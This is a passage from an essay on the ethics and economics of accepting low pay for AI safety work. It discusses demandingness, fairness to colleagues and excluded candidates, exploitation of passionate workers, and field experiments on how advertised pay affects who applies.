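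*Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) calls the helper's sacrifice "a red herring" and argues that utilitarianism is too demanding because it makes people responsible for too much. If that is right, MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord have not fully answered the objection by showing that giving requires little sacrifice. Ana could easily afford to take the nonprofit job and still object to being held responsible for every disaster she might have helped prevent.

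### Saints and the supererogatory

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good to do but not wrong to leave undone. Most people would put a large pay cut for a good cause in this category. They would also include giving money away instead of spending it on luxuries such as fashionable clothes. Singer disagrees about the luxuries, and thinks it is wrong for well-off people not to give that money away.

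Singer discusses J. O. Urmson's defence of the ordinary view. Urmson's 1958 essay *Saints and Heroes* describes duties as the rules people need in order to live together. Society needs everybody to refrain from murder, but it doesn't need everybody to be generous to strangers. Singer replies that this explains why people draw the line where they do but doesn't justify it. Urmson, like Henry Sidgwick before him, also worried that people might give up on a moral code that asked too much. Singer thinks people's sense of what is too much depends on those around them, so giving away half one's income seems absurd only where a rich person who gives 5% is considered generous. The same may be true of pay cuts, which probably seem more normal at a nonprofit full of former company staff than at the company they left.

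Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, doubts that people should want to be as good as possible. She finds something strangely barren in the life of someone who spends every hour raising money for Oxfam and has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or practise tennis. She describes a Loving Saint, who is happy to give things up for other people, and a Rational Saint, who minds the loss but accepts it out of duty. Wolf finds both troubling. When the Loving Saint cheerfully gives up a fishing trip, she wonders "at how little he loves these other things".

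That remark may sting people who are proud of needing little money. Some of them may have cheap tastes because they have never cared much about anything. But novels and oboe practice cost little, and a frugal person can love them as much as anyone. They do take time, so working long hours is a greater threat than low pay to the kind of life Wolf values. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies to her that saints have joys of their own and have rarely been dull, and accepting a government salary doesn't make anyone a saint anyway.

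Part of the disagreement about duty is over what the word means. *The Demandingness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, suggests that utilitarians can give up the ordinary idea of a moral requirement and say only that people ideally ought to do what is best. Similarly, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Morality Is Still Demanding* says that many utilitarians call an act obligatory if it is what a person has most reason to do, while most other people mean that the person would deserve blame for not doing it.

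Giving up the money would be a small sacrifice for Ana, which makes it more likely that she has most reason to take the job or donate. She also can't excuse herself by saying that she cannot afford to. But to blame her, other people would need to know that her other sacrifices would be small too, and only she is likely to know how she feels about the work, her colleagues and the life she would be leaving. She may reasonably conclude that she ought to take the job, but other people are in a much weaker position to tell her so.

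### Whether a cheap choice deserves credit

If Ana takes the nonprofit job, someone may say that she deserves no credit because she has given up so little, and they would be partly right. In *On Satisfying Duties to Assist*, Barry and Lawford-Smith imagine a woman with a rare antibody whose blood donations save hundreds of lives and take her almost no effort. It would be unreasonable for her to stop on the grounds that she had already done enough. So people judge whether someone has done their share by effort as well as results.

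Barry and Lawford-Smith argue that lost utility is the wrong measure of effort. A rich miser who is distraught at giving away a few dollars has not done his duty just because it hurt him. They contrast him with a doctor who spends much of her time volunteering in war and disaster zones and works part-time to support herself. She loses no utility, because she would find ordinary full-time practice tedious, yet she has clearly done her duty and perhaps far more. Measuring by utility would also penalise people for improving their characters, because someone who learned to enjoy helping would then owe more than someone who still hated it. A post on an Oxford University ethics blog, *How morality might ask less of scrooges (and more of kinder folks)*, raises the same problem.

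Barry and Lawford-Smith would instead count the money, time, effort and physical risk that people take on, and weigh each by how much it should reasonably affect someone in that position. A poor person who gives $100 does more towards their duty than a rich person who gives the same amount. A pay cut of $380,000 a year therefore counts for less from Ana than from Ben, because she is richer. But if Ben had a twin with the same income who didn't care about money, the twin's pay cut would count for just as much as Ben's. Under Singer's strong principle, anyone to whom money matters less must give up more, whether because they are rich or because they don't care about it.

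Barry and Lawford-Smith allow that, even for people who have done their share, it may always be wrong to refuse to help prevent a catastrophe when helping takes no significant further sacrifice. A wealthy researcher who has already spent five years at a nonprofit could still have a duty to answer a former colleague's question about a dangerous model. The principle would not require another five years in the job, which would be a significant sacrifice of time and effort even for someone who no longer needs a salary.

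## Fairness to colleagues, to excluded candidates and to the volunteers

If Ana accepts $120,000 from the nonprofit, her colleagues may find it harder to ask for more, and good candidates who can't live on that salary may never enter the field. This may also be unfair to Ana, because she would bear the cost of work that benefits everyone.

### Why the cost should fall on those who need less

Ana would lose less than Ben by taking the nonprofit job, but Ben gains as much from a safer world as she does. Friends who share a meal don't usually expect whoever needs the money least to pay the whole bill, and Ana may ask why safety work should be different.

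Suppose the nonprofit needs one of them for ten years. The table shows how much log utility each would lose over that period, using their incomes from the earlier example.

| Arrangement | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Total (rounded separately) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana does all ten years | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Each does five years | 3.2 | 7.1 | 10.4 |
| Ana does 6.9 years and Ben does 3.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.9 |
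| Ana does all ten years and Ben pays her $40,000 a year | 5.5 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Ana does all ten years and Ben pays her $146,000 a year | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

Taking turns costs much more than having Ana do all the work while Ben sends her money. How much he should send depends on what fairness means. If he sends $40,000 a year, they both end up with $460,000. If he sends $146,000, their losses are equal, but Ana ends up with $566,000 and Ben with $354,000, because equal losses preserve the lead she had from her investments.

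It also matters where Ana's investments came from. If she inherited them, or joined an AI company just before its shares soared, she can hardly complain about using her luck to benefit others. If she saved the money from a salary like Ben's while he spent his, she would be penalised for saving. *Productive Justice* (Berkey, 2026), an encyclopedia entry on who should do the work that a just society needs, suggests that people with unjust advantages may have to do much more of it than they do now. It starts from the philosopher Tommie Shelby's argument that people whom American society has left in ghetto poverty do not wrong their fellow citizens by refusing to work. If the badly treated may decline, more of the work falls to the better off. This is a reason to ask more of some rich candidates, but not of a graduate student who happens to need little.

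Or perhaps Ben shouldn't need the extra money either. *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (Cohen, 1991) argues against a common defence of high pay, which relies on the political philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are justified if they make the worst-off people better off. For example, supporters of the British government's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax, from 60% to 40%, could argue that talented people work harder when they keep more of their pay, which helps the poor.

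Cohen accepts that rich people would work less at a 60% tax rate, and imagines them arguing for a lower rate to the poor in person. A listener could ask why they would work less when they would still be much better off than anyone in the audience. They can't reply that the inequality is necessary, because their own choices make it necessary. Cohen compares them to a kidnapper who argues that children belong with their parents, so the parents should pay the ransom.

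Premise 3 of the argument for low-paid work, that low pay keeps good candidates away, is open to the same criticism. An employer has to treat it as a fact, but Ben can't, because he is one of the candidates whose decisions make it true.

Cohen makes an exception for overworked surgeons who would be miserable without their high pay, because he thinks the money only compensates them for the strain of the job. He also accepts that everyone has a modest right to put their own interests first, though he doubts that it could justify the gap between rich and poor in Britain. He sets aside people who threaten to work less but are bluffing. A researcher who demands the top of METR's pay range but would happily accept the bottom is bluffing in this sense.

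Cohen's best-known example is a woman who could be a doctor or a gardener. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, calls her Sarah and sets out Cohen's figures. At her society's standard salary of £20,000, she would rather be a gardener. For £50,000 she would be a doctor, and she would do far more good as one. Cohen thinks she ought to be a doctor for £20,000, because she would still enjoy her work more than most people enjoy theirs, but he doesn't think the state may force her to.

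If £50,000 is the least that Sarah would accept to work as a doctor and her utility is logarithmic, being a doctor is as bad for her as losing 60% of her income. That is a loss of 0.92, compared with Ana's 0.64. An argument based on personal sacrifice would therefore excuse Sarah if someone equally able minded medicine less. Cohen would not excuse her, since he asks only whether her life would still be at least as good as other people's.

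Cohen's view therefore requires everyone who could do the job and still live as well as most people to accept ordinary pay, however much they would miss the money. This includes Ben, because a salary of $120,000 is well above the $85,000 median household income in Killingsworth's sample, and testing AI models is probably more interesting than most work. But the view doesn't require anyone to live worse than others do, so it would excuse a parent who couldn't afford childcare on a fellowship stipend. Staff at the frontier companies would have to accept ordinary pay too, if their work is useful. Ana's greater wealth gives her no special duty to take the nonprofit job on this view, and the remedy for it is presumably to tax her investments.

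Some critics say that Cohen restricts people's freedom to choose their work. He replies that Sarah is free if she becomes a doctor out of conviction, just as a ban on murder doesn't make decent people less free. Lang objects that this takes the duty for granted. Choosing work is one of the main ways people express themselves, so how much a duty would limit that choice bears on whether they have it. Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, argues that people may choose jobs for many reasons, and so can justify many of the incentive payments that Cohen condemns. Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, thinks Cohen doesn't go far enough. Cohen would let the state take people's money by force to help the poor, and she finds his reasons for not letting it direct their labour too weak.

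Rawls meant his principle for institutions such as the tax system, not for individual decisions. According to a review of Cohen's 2008 book *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, this doesn't mean Rawls thought it perfectly just for people to use rare talents to get more money. He left open which principles should govern their conduct.

John Holbo (2009) makes a more practical objection in *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, a blog post on Cohen's book. He agrees that a doctor shouldn't be trimming roses while bombs are falling. But if a country is short of doctors in peacetime because the government has capped their pay at £20,000, he argues, the government should raise the cap, because one gardener heroically becoming a doctor won't end the shortage. A reader replied that justice can still require someone to become a doctor even if that doesn't solve the system-wide problem.

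CAISI, the US government institute, looks like Holbo's peacetime case because Congress could give it more money, and one recruit on low pay doesn't change that. But on a small team, one good evaluator may make a noticeable difference, and people who expect an AI disaster within a few years may feel that they are already at war. The weight of Holbo's objection in AI safety depends mainly on whether those people are right.

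### Duties to work, with and without force

Several of Holbo's readers worried about how Sarah would know that her society needed doctors more than gardeners. High wages normally signal where workers are needed. In a 1981 book, Joseph Carens proposed a way to keep this signal without the inequality. Employers would compete for workers and set wages as they do now, but heavy taxes would even out take-home pay. People would have a duty to take the job with the highest pre-tax wage, because they would contribute most there. Holbo doubted that anyone would chase wages they couldn't keep. Another reader answered that Cohen's argument requires only that people with the right ideals could do so.

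Under Carens's rule, Ana and Ben would both take the company job over the nonprofit one because it pays more. Berkey reports a standard objection to the rule, that caring for a relative is valuable work even though the market often pays nothing for it. The same is true of preventing a disaster, since most of the people it would protect aren't customers of METR or CAISI. Carens can still hold that people have a duty to contribute fully, but salary is a poor guide to how someone in AI safety should fulfil it.

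Lucas Stanczyk asked in 2012 whether a state may go further. His paper, also called *Productive Justice*, argues that three common beliefs can't all be true:

- People do nothing unjust by choosing any legal job they like.
- The state may not assign people to jobs, except to protect basic liberties, as when it conscripts soldiers.
- Justice requires a society to provide more than basic liberties, for example medical care.

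Suppose no doctor will work in a poor region. If no doctor has done wrong, and the state may not send one, it's hard to say what is unjust about the patients going without care. Offering more money doesn't always help, because poor countries can't match the salaries in rich ones, and rich countries may have more urgent uses for the money. Stanczyk would let the state require new doctors to serve for a time in neglected areas in return for their training, or to stay in the country, provided that it shares the burden fairly.

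A government that pays for doctorates in machine learning could copy this and require two years of testing AI models. Ana and Ben would then serve for equal periods, regardless of their savings. Berkey's objection to Stanczyk would apply here too. He imagines a country that gets the 1,000 new doctors it needs each year, but too few of them go to poor regions. When it introduces two years of compulsory service, some students choose other careers to avoid it, and the country gets only 800 new doctors a year. To guarantee enough doctors, it would have to conscript people into medical school. Berkey thinks it is better to accept that individuals can have a duty to volunteer, since anyone willing to force people into such work can hardly deny that they ought to do it.

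### Undercutting other applicants

A volunteer who offers to work for less is also competing with people who can't make the same offer. Kaleem (2025) described this problem from the applicant's side in *Should I tell EA orgs I'll work for much less than advertised?*, a question posted in October 2025 about organisations linked to effective altruism ("EA"). Kaleem had been out of work for about ten months and was living very comfortably in Johannesburg on about $15,000 a year after tax. The same life in Boston would have cost about $90,000. Many of the jobs paid $40,000 to $100,000, and Kaleem wondered whether it would be wrong to say in an application that $15,000 would be enough.

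Kaleem saw advantages for employers. A funder might back a project that had seemed too expensive, or an organisation might be able to hire two people instead of one. But Kaleem also suspected that employers might take a cheap candidate for a weak one, keep someone they should let go, or start to resent colleagues who cost more. Kaleem also saw a risk of a race to the bottom that would favour richer applicants.

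Patrick Gruban, who works at the careers organisation Successif, replied that as an employer he would not want to depend on someone accepting less than the market rate. He might be tempted to keep that person despite poor work, which would undermine the rest of the team. He preferred to choose the best candidate first and discuss salary last, so that it wouldn't bias the choice. He made an exception for new organisations that couldn't otherwise hire anyone, and for jobs that might exist only because someone would do them for low pay.

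Another commenter, ethai, argued that if Kaleem left, the organisation wouldn't have the budget to hire a replacement at a normal salary and might have to drop work it had promised to do. Some funders would see that as a sign of bad management. Tobias Häberli added that many organisations have salary policies that rule out such offers.

These replies don't show that employers should ignore what candidates cost. Suppose Kaleem's work would be worth $300,000 a year to a charity and a rival's work $350,000. If the rival costs $100,000 and Kaleem costs $15,000, the charity is $35,000 better off hiring Kaleem, and it can spend what it saves on salary on its cause. An employer that discusses salary only at the end might never find this out. The rival has no more right to the job than a charity's printer has to next year's order. This calculation holds only if the charity can put the savings to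 use and judges both candidates accurately, which is hard once it knows one of them is nearly free.

Volunteers may also underestimate what an organisation gives up to take them on. Kaufman suggests that people who know they cost an organisation little money may hold themselves to a lower standard, forgetting that they may be filling a place a more productive person could have had, and that at many good organisations managers' time is scarcer than money.

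Colleagues have a different complaint. It seems unfair to pay one person less than another for doing the same job equally well, and an equal-pay rule protects people who are bad at bargaining. But equal pay can still involve unequal sacrifices. Suppose the nonprofit employs both Ana and Ben and has $382,500 a year for their salaries.

| | Ana's salary | Ben's salary | Ana's loss | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
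| Equal pay | $191,250 | $191,250 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Pay by need | $120,000 | $262,500 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Pay by need is closer to Karl Marx's slogan, "from each according to their ability, to each according to their needs". It lowers the total loss from 1.45 to 1.29 and keeps Ben from carrying twice Ana's burden. However, the nonprofit would have to ask staff about their savings, partners' incomes and children, and decide whether an expensive flat is a need. People who spent all they earned would be paid more than people who saved.

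Paying staff according to where they live is a milder form of pay by need, because it relies on public information. Häberli mentions that Giving What We Can adjusts half of each salary for the local cost of living. If prices in Johannesburg are a sixth of those in Boston, as Kaleem's figures suggest, this rule would reduce a $90,000 salary to $52,500, which is still three and a half times what Kaleem needed.

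A salary waiver, in which the employer offers everyone the same pay and Ana gives some back, might avoid the conflict if it stayed private, but Kaufman worries that waivers rarely do. He thinks it is much easier to press people into accepting lower pay than into donating. If funders began to read waivers as a sign that staff believed in their organisation, managers might press employees to waive some of their pay. Ben would then be under pressure to match a gift that Ana can afford far more easily. Ana would also find it awkward to ask for a raise if she took $75,000 of a $100,000 salary, because she could increase her own pay at any time by waiving less.

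Kaleem's alternative was to accept the lowest advertised salary and give the surplus to charity. That leaves the budget intact for a successor and doesn't tempt the employer to keep an underperforming worker because they are cheap. It also lets Kaleem compete with other candidates on equal terms, at least on pay.

### Jobs that only the well-off can take

People who can't afford a low-paid job usually miss out by not applying, rather than by losing to another candidate. Kaleem notes that in some fields only very rich people can take the unpaid internships or fellowships they need to get started. Requiring unpaid work in this way favours people from richer families.

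Zookeeping is hard to get into and does not pay much. *Job Calling and Perceived Work Stress in Zookeepers* (Kemsley, 2018) reports that large zoos may get more than a hundred applications for one job and that many people volunteer for years to get in. Of the 147 keepers in Kemsley's own survey, recruited through a Facebook group, 82% had at least a four-year degree and 59% earned less than $30,000 a year. *What zookeepers want you to know* (urbpan, 2014) quotes the book *The Purpose Economy*, which says that two thirds of keepers need a second job or help from family.

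Neither set of figures covers the keepers' parents or the people who gave up, so we can't tell from them how many poorer applicants the system excludes. But someone without family support or time for a second job would clearly find it hard to last. AI safety fellowships are easier to enter because they pay, but fellows still face gaps between posts and the risk of not finding another. Kaleem spent about $12,500 on living expenses during ten months without work. The same ten months in Boston would have cost about $75,000, so a person without savings would have had to take another job.

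Low pay also deprives the field of talent. Suppose 100 candidates apply for ten posts, 20 of them are rich, and rich and poor candidates are equally able on average. If the pay is high enough for everyone to accept, the employer can hire the best ten, who will on average be better than about 95% of the candidates. If only the rich can accept, the employer must choose ten of those 20, and the average hire will be better than about 74%. The loss is smaller where interviews are a poor guide to ability, but a field that relies on people like Ana still rules out most candidates before assessing them.

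A steady supply of rich volunteers can hide this loss. The employer fills its posts, so its pay seems adequate, and nobody counts the people who never applied. The effect would build up if senior staff recruited from their own circles. Research on AI risk bears on how much danger the public should accept, and a field whose members all have savings might misjudge what others would lose from, say, a sudden collapse in jobs.

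In 2026 a young critic of AI companies made a similar complaint about what people give up by staying out of them. A Harvard professor who also had a well-paid job at an AI company had reassured readers that they would be okay. The critic compared this to someone on a hill telling a village on the beach not to worry about a tsunami. Young people who refuse company jobs on principle lose prestige, but they also lose security in what the critic called a terrible job market, while the professor probably had more savings than the critic could build up in another ten years.

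The professor agreed that he was comfortable, but answered that nobody is safe if the danger is human extinction. He respected the critic's refusal to work at an AI company, but was not sure why someone mainly afraid for their job would make that choice. The critic feared both extinction and losing their job. This creates a conflict for anyone who cares about fairness. The argument from marginal utility supports the critic, because it excuses people without savings from taking low pay, but it also excludes them from the work unless somebody raises the pay.

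Ana can do little about this by turning the job down, because it would probably go to another rich candidate or to nobody, and Ben still couldn't afford to take it. The complaint is better directed at employers and their funders. Ana could help more by taking the company job and topping up Ben's salary.

### When willingness becomes exploitation

In his influential 1996 book *Exploitation*, Alan Wertheimer defined exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even in a deal that both sides agree to and gain from. If a driver stuck in a blizzard pays ten times the usual price for a tow, both the driver and the owner of the tow truck are better off, but the owner has profited unfairly from the driver's lack of alternatives. Wertheimer took the fair price to be roughly what a competitive market would set, where neither side has special power over the other.

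By this test, low pay in AI safety isn't always exploitation. Ana can leave for a $500,000 job, so the nonprofit has no power over her. No shareholders profit from the pay she gives up, and the money goes toward a goal she shares. The test is harder to apply to someone with few options. Many nonprofits pay unfairly if the fair price is what the companies would pay for the same skills, but if it's what a typical nonprofit has to pay to fill the post, even very low pay can be fair as long as enough people love the work.

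Experiments by Kim, Campbell and colleagues, in *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (2020), suggest that an employer can also take advantage of a person's devotion. They ran seven studies and a meta-analysis, with more than 2,400 participants in total, including students, managers and people recruited online, according to *Love your job?* (2019), an account from Duke University, where some of the team worked. In one study, the account reports, participants read about an artist whose boss asked him to leave a day in the park with his family, or to clean the office bathroom. They thought this more legitimate if they had read that the artist was strongly passionate about his job. In another study, participants found it more legitimate to exploit artists and social workers than store clerks and bill collectors.

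Two beliefs explained the difference. Participants assumed that a passionate worker would have volunteered for the extra work anyway and would find it rewarding in itself. Both beliefs may be true of Ana. They are also close to the reasoning behind low pay in AI safety, that committed people will accept less. An employer who reasons this way might be right about the average applicant and still be making excuses for how it treats a particular one.

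People also infer passion from poor treatment. Participants who read about a doctoral student whose supervisor was verbally abusive and set unreasonable deadlines rated the student as more passionate than one whose supervisor behaved well. People who strongly believed that the world is just were most likely to make this inference, perhaps because they find it easier to imagine a hidden reward than to admit that something is unfair. So a colleague who sees a researcher on a tiny stipend may assume that the researcher doesn't mind.

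Most of these are judgements about imaginary workers, and they don't show how often real managers behave this way or that commitment is bad for people. The researchers note that passionate workers report less stress and depression, and they see nothing wrong in letting people work extra hours if they want to. According to Gold (2019), in *Duke Fuqua's Kay*, they object when managers, who control promotions, ask passionate staff to do more than others on the grounds that they enjoy it. If Ana offers to work one Saturday, she isn't being unfair to herself, but her manager would be unfair to give her the next Saturday shift because she is the one who loves the job.

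In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed American zookeepers to form hypotheses, which they tested in a survey of keepers at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Kemsley reports that 91% of the keepers in their research believed they were meant for the job or had always been that kind of person, and 70% said their commitment to the animals motivated them more than money did. In the survey, keepers with a strong sense of calling found more meaning in their work. They were also more likely to regard it as a moral duty and to give up pay, free time and comfort for it.

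Keepers with a stronger calling earned less, which Thompson found alarming. He suggested in BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* that managers might pay them less because they know they won't quit. That would be exploitation in Wertheimer's sense, since the manager would be using the keeper's attachment as leverage. But devoted keepers may simply accept jobs at badly paying zoos that others turn down. The survey can't easily separate these explanations, and the link may not be general, since a survey of laboratory animal caretakers found that those with a calling earned more.

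Devotion also gives workers some power. Thompson says that zookeepers with a calling judge their zoo in moral terms, so disagreements with its managers leave them outraged and not just disappointed, and they can make trouble for those managers. A safety group that hires people for their commitment should expect the same, and its staff may object loudly if they think it has become too lenient with an AI company. That makes it harder to exploit them quietly, as long as they object to their own treatment as readily as they defend the mission.

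The University of Groningen's *The dark side of passion* warns managers about workers who agree to be exploited because they think it will make them more virtuous, and advises managers to encourage them to refuse unreasonable requests. People who accept low pay to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe may be especially prone to this, because almost any evening off can look selfish compared with preventing one. Savings help, because workers who can afford to quit are freer to refuse. The workers most at risk are those who care deeply about the cause and have little money.

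## Whether low pay attracts the committed

Some employers hope that modest pay will keep out people who don't care about the mission, as well as save money. If they are right, Ana's willingness to work for $120,000 is itself a reason to hire her, and a nonprofit that raised its salary to attract Ben might also attract people it would rather not employ.

In 2022, as money was flowing into effective altruism, a former organiser for the climate group Extinction Rebellion made this case. The organiser accepted salaries of $80,000 but worried about those above $150,000, or more than 20% above what similar jobs paid elsewhere. The organiser argued that high salaries would attract people who cared less about helping others, and that in a small organisation they would soon affect the work. A researcher might choose the most interesting questions instead of the most useful ones. An operations manager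 might hire similar people until the committed staff were in a minority. The organiser had once seen two such colleagues disrupt the work of ten others and nearly drive out some of the best.

High pay might even put off the most committed applicants, because they want to make a difference and someone good would probably take a well-paid job if they didn't. The organiser suggested paying at most 80% of the market rate, and a smaller share in better-paid fields, so a job that pays $200,000 elsewhere might pay $120,000. People with dependants would get more, although a commenter pointed out that American employers generally aren't allowed to consider dependants when they set pay. The organiser also acknowledged that anyone who expects powerful AI very soon may be right to put talent ahead of shared values.

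### Why committed workers accept less

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, put a similar idea into an economic model. They study public bureaucracies and nonprofits, whose staff often have mission motivation, meaning that they are willing to do a job because they care about its purpose. In its simplest form, the idea fits on one line. Let w be the pay at the nonprofit, r the best pay the worker could get elsewhere, and m the amount of money the mission is worth to them. The worker takes the nonprofit job if

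w + m ≥ r

The lowest pay the worker would accept, called the reservation wage, is therefore r − m. It falls as the worker cares more about the mission. If the nonprofit pays less than r, only people who care about the mission will accept.

These workers also need less incentive pay. An evaluator who wants to know whether an AI model is dangerous has a reason to run one more test even without a bonus. An employer that hires people who share its mission can therefore save on bonuses as well as salaries.

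Besley and Ghatak add that such hiring can make an organisation resistant to new ideas. A safety group whose staff all joined out of enthusiasm for one way of controlling AI might be slow to switch to a better one.

### What accepting low pay reveals

The inequality measures the mission's value in dollars, but a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. If Ana and Ben both take the nonprofit job, each gives up $380,000 a year. Ben's choice is much stronger evidence that he cares, because the money is worth more to him. The table shows how much the mission must be worth to four people who accept $120,000, expressed as the rise in spending that would benefit them as much as the mission does. It assumes logarithmic utility and no other differences between the jobs.

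| Candidate | Spending with the best other offer | Spending with the nonprofit job | The mission must be worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | $500,000 | $120,000 | a 4.2-fold rise |
| Ana | $800,000 | $420,000 | a 1.9-fold rise |
| Ben, if he also paid $70,000 a year for a relative's care | $430,000 | $50,000 | an 8.6-fold rise |
| Someone whose best other offer is $110,000 | $110,000 | $120,000 | nothing |

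The last candidate accepts because the job is a pay rise. Ana accepts if she cares moderately about the work. Ben, who has a sick relative to support, might care more than either of them and still have to refuse. An employer that doesn't know about Ana's investments or the last candidate's lack of other offers can't tell why each of them accepted.

Suppose 100 equally able people are considering the job. Half are committed and value the mission as much as a fivefold rise in spending. The other half are lukewarm and value it as much as a doubling. If they all had Ben's finances, the 50 committed people would accept and the 50 lukewarm people would refuse, so low pay would separate the two groups perfectly. Now suppose that in each half, 15 people have Ana's investments, ten have no offer above $120,000, ten support a relative, and only 15 have Ben's finances. Then 40 committed and 25 lukewarm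 people accept. Committed people make up 62% of those who accept, which is not much higher than their 50% share of the candidates, and the employer loses ten committed candidates because they support relatives.

People who replied to the organiser made similar points without calculations. One knew committed effective altruists who supported children, ageing parents or a partner who couldn't work. Another said they would happily spend every waking hour on the cause, but wanted to afford a house and a family, and suspected that praise for low pay was a bias against people over 25. A third thought plenty of people from the wider charity world would accept modest pay without sharing effective altruism's principles.

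That third commenter had also helped with a study of altruistic attitudes in the general population. It found that willingness to give to others, including distant strangers, had a correlation of only about 0.24 with a preference for the most effective ways of helping. Another commenter replied that 0.24 is not small by the standards of personality research, that a related measure gave 0.39, and that both figures were hard to interpret because of how the researchers had built their scales. Even if the correlation is 0.39, there could be many generous people who don't much care which method works best. In AI safety, such a person might gladly accept a fellowship stipend but work on a project that doesn't make anyone safer.

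The best defence of low pay as a test of commitment is that other tests are easy to cheat. Applicants can learn what committed people say in interviews, and the organiser doubted that recruiters could tell someone who scores seven out of ten for altruism from someone who scores eight. Giving up money is harder to fake, but only for applicants who would miss it. A rich applicant who wants to work on AI safety for the prestige can pass this test more easily than a committed applicant with a mortgage.

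### Experiments with job adverts

Economists have tested the claim by randomly varying job adverts and recording who applied. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme that hired 350 people in 2011 to find out which public services were lacking in poor and often violent districts. Some recruitment sites announced a higher salary than others. Applicants then sat a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and motivation.

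In Uganda, the charity BRAC was recruiting women to visit households and give basic health care. BRAC pays them no salary but lets them earn a margin on goods they sell, such as soap and salt, so their earnings vary widely. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, had recruiters show each village a leaflet with one true figure for existing workers' monthly earnings: the lowest (7,000 shillings, about $2), the average (30,000) or the highest (200,000, about $59). The job's terms were the same everywhere.

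*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with Zambia's health ministry, which was creating a new post for rural health workers. In half the districts, recruitment posters asked people to serve their community. In the other half, they invited people to "gain skills and boost your career" and mentioned later jobs such as nurse. Neither poster stated the pay, which the government had not yet decided, so the experiment tested the appeal of future rewards, not of a higher starting salary.

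| | Mexico | Uganda | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Dal Bó and colleagues | Deserranno | Ashraf and colleagues |
| What the adverts varied | Pay of 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month (about $375 or $500) | Lowest, average or highest earnings of existing workers | Serving the community or building a career |
| Scale | 106 recruitment sites, 2,254 applicants | 315 villages, 4,863 potential applicants | 48 districts, 1,585 interviewed applicants |
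| Ability of applicants who saw the more rewarding advert | 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test | No difference in education | Average exam score of 24.8 instead of 23.3 |
| Their motivation | 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of public service motivation | Past health volunteers 36% less likely to apply than with the lowest figure | About the same among the ablest, apparently lower among the rest |

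In Mexico, the higher salary attracted people who had earned 22% more in their previous jobs, and they seemed no less public-spirited than applicants offered the lower salary. Dal Bó and colleagues explain that this depends on how ability and public spirit are correlated in the population. If able people are no more public-spirited than others, higher pay should attract abler but less motivated applicants on average, whereas a strong enough positive correlation means higher pay improves both.

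The finding on motivation rests mainly on a questionnaire. Applicants for public service jobs rated their agreement with 40 statements about public service, compassion and self-sacrifice, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Dal Bó and colleagues argue that few did, since applicants had signed an honour code and their answers fitted with the rest of the data. But the results on past behaviour were mixed. At the low-wage sites, 60.5% of applicants had done charity work in the past year, almost ten percentage points more than at the high-wage sites, and there was no real difference in volunteering.

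The lower Mexican salary was at about the 65th percentile of wages in the region, and the higher one was at about the 80th. Both were good by local standards, so the experiment can't show who would have applied for a salary that was hard to live on.

The Ugandan results (Deserranno 2020, *Essays in Development*) support the organiser's worry. Women who had never volunteered in health care were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest figure as when they saw the lowest. When researchers later invited successful applicants to donate privately to a public health charity, those recruited with the highest figure gave 55% less. They were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

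Some of them must have quit because they expected $59 a month and earned far less. But when Deserranno adjusted for how public-spirited the workers were, the differences in quitting between the groups shrank by 40%, which suggests that much of the problem was who had applied. The more committed women visited more households, did more checks on pregnant women and new mothers, and sold more goods. In this case, a promise of money made such women scarcer. J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on policies against poverty, reports in *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* that BRAC now presents the job more as volunteering and says less about the earnings.

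Zambia's health ministry had feared the same result. Its head of human resources asked Ashraf and colleagues whether workers who saw themselves as civil servants would still be connected to their community. The researchers found that the fear was justified for weaker applicants but not for the strongest. They argue that able people have better alternatives, so those who apply for a modest job in a village must care about the village. Selection panels gave most weight to ability, so they hired people who were more able and just as committed.

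All the recruits trained together for a year and learned the same facts about their career prospects, so the posters could affect performance only by changing who applied. Compared with the other recruits, those who had answered the career poster made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

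### Scientists who accept less to publish

There is less evidence on pay and motivation among researchers. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied biologists with doctorates who had each received several job offers, so he could compare what different firms offered the same person. An early version of the paper found that firms that let their scientists publish paid about 25% less, close to the 20% that Sanders and Schneier report for industry research jobs.

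The discount appeared only when Stern compared offers to the same scientist, probably because better scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom to publish. Stern also notes that publishing may make a firm more productive, and that the firm may share some of the gain with its scientists. The discount is therefore the pay scientists give up to publish, minus whatever share of the gain they receive.

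Stern's result supports Adam Smith's idea of compensating wage differences, that people will give up pay for work they value. But the biologists gave up pay for the chance to publish, which helps a scientist's reputation as well as the public. Similarly, a researcher who leaves a secretive AI company for a safety nonprofit may want to prevent a catastrophe, or may want to publish under their own name again. The nonprofit can't tell these two people apart by their willingness to accept low pay, and they may react very differently if it later has to keep some findings secret for safety reasons.

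### Why the results differ, and what carries over to AI safety

Deserranno attributes the contrast with Mexico and Zambia to her applicants knowing almost nothing about the job. BRAC was new to their villages, and the work combined caring for people with selling them things. A woman who read that she could earn 200,000 shillings had reason to think that the job was mostly selling. Of the women who saw the lowest figure, 40.3% thought that health promoters did the job mainly for the money. The share was 6.9 percentage points higher among those who saw the highest figure. The Mexican job was a salaried post with the federal government, so applicants could learn little about the work from a higher wage.

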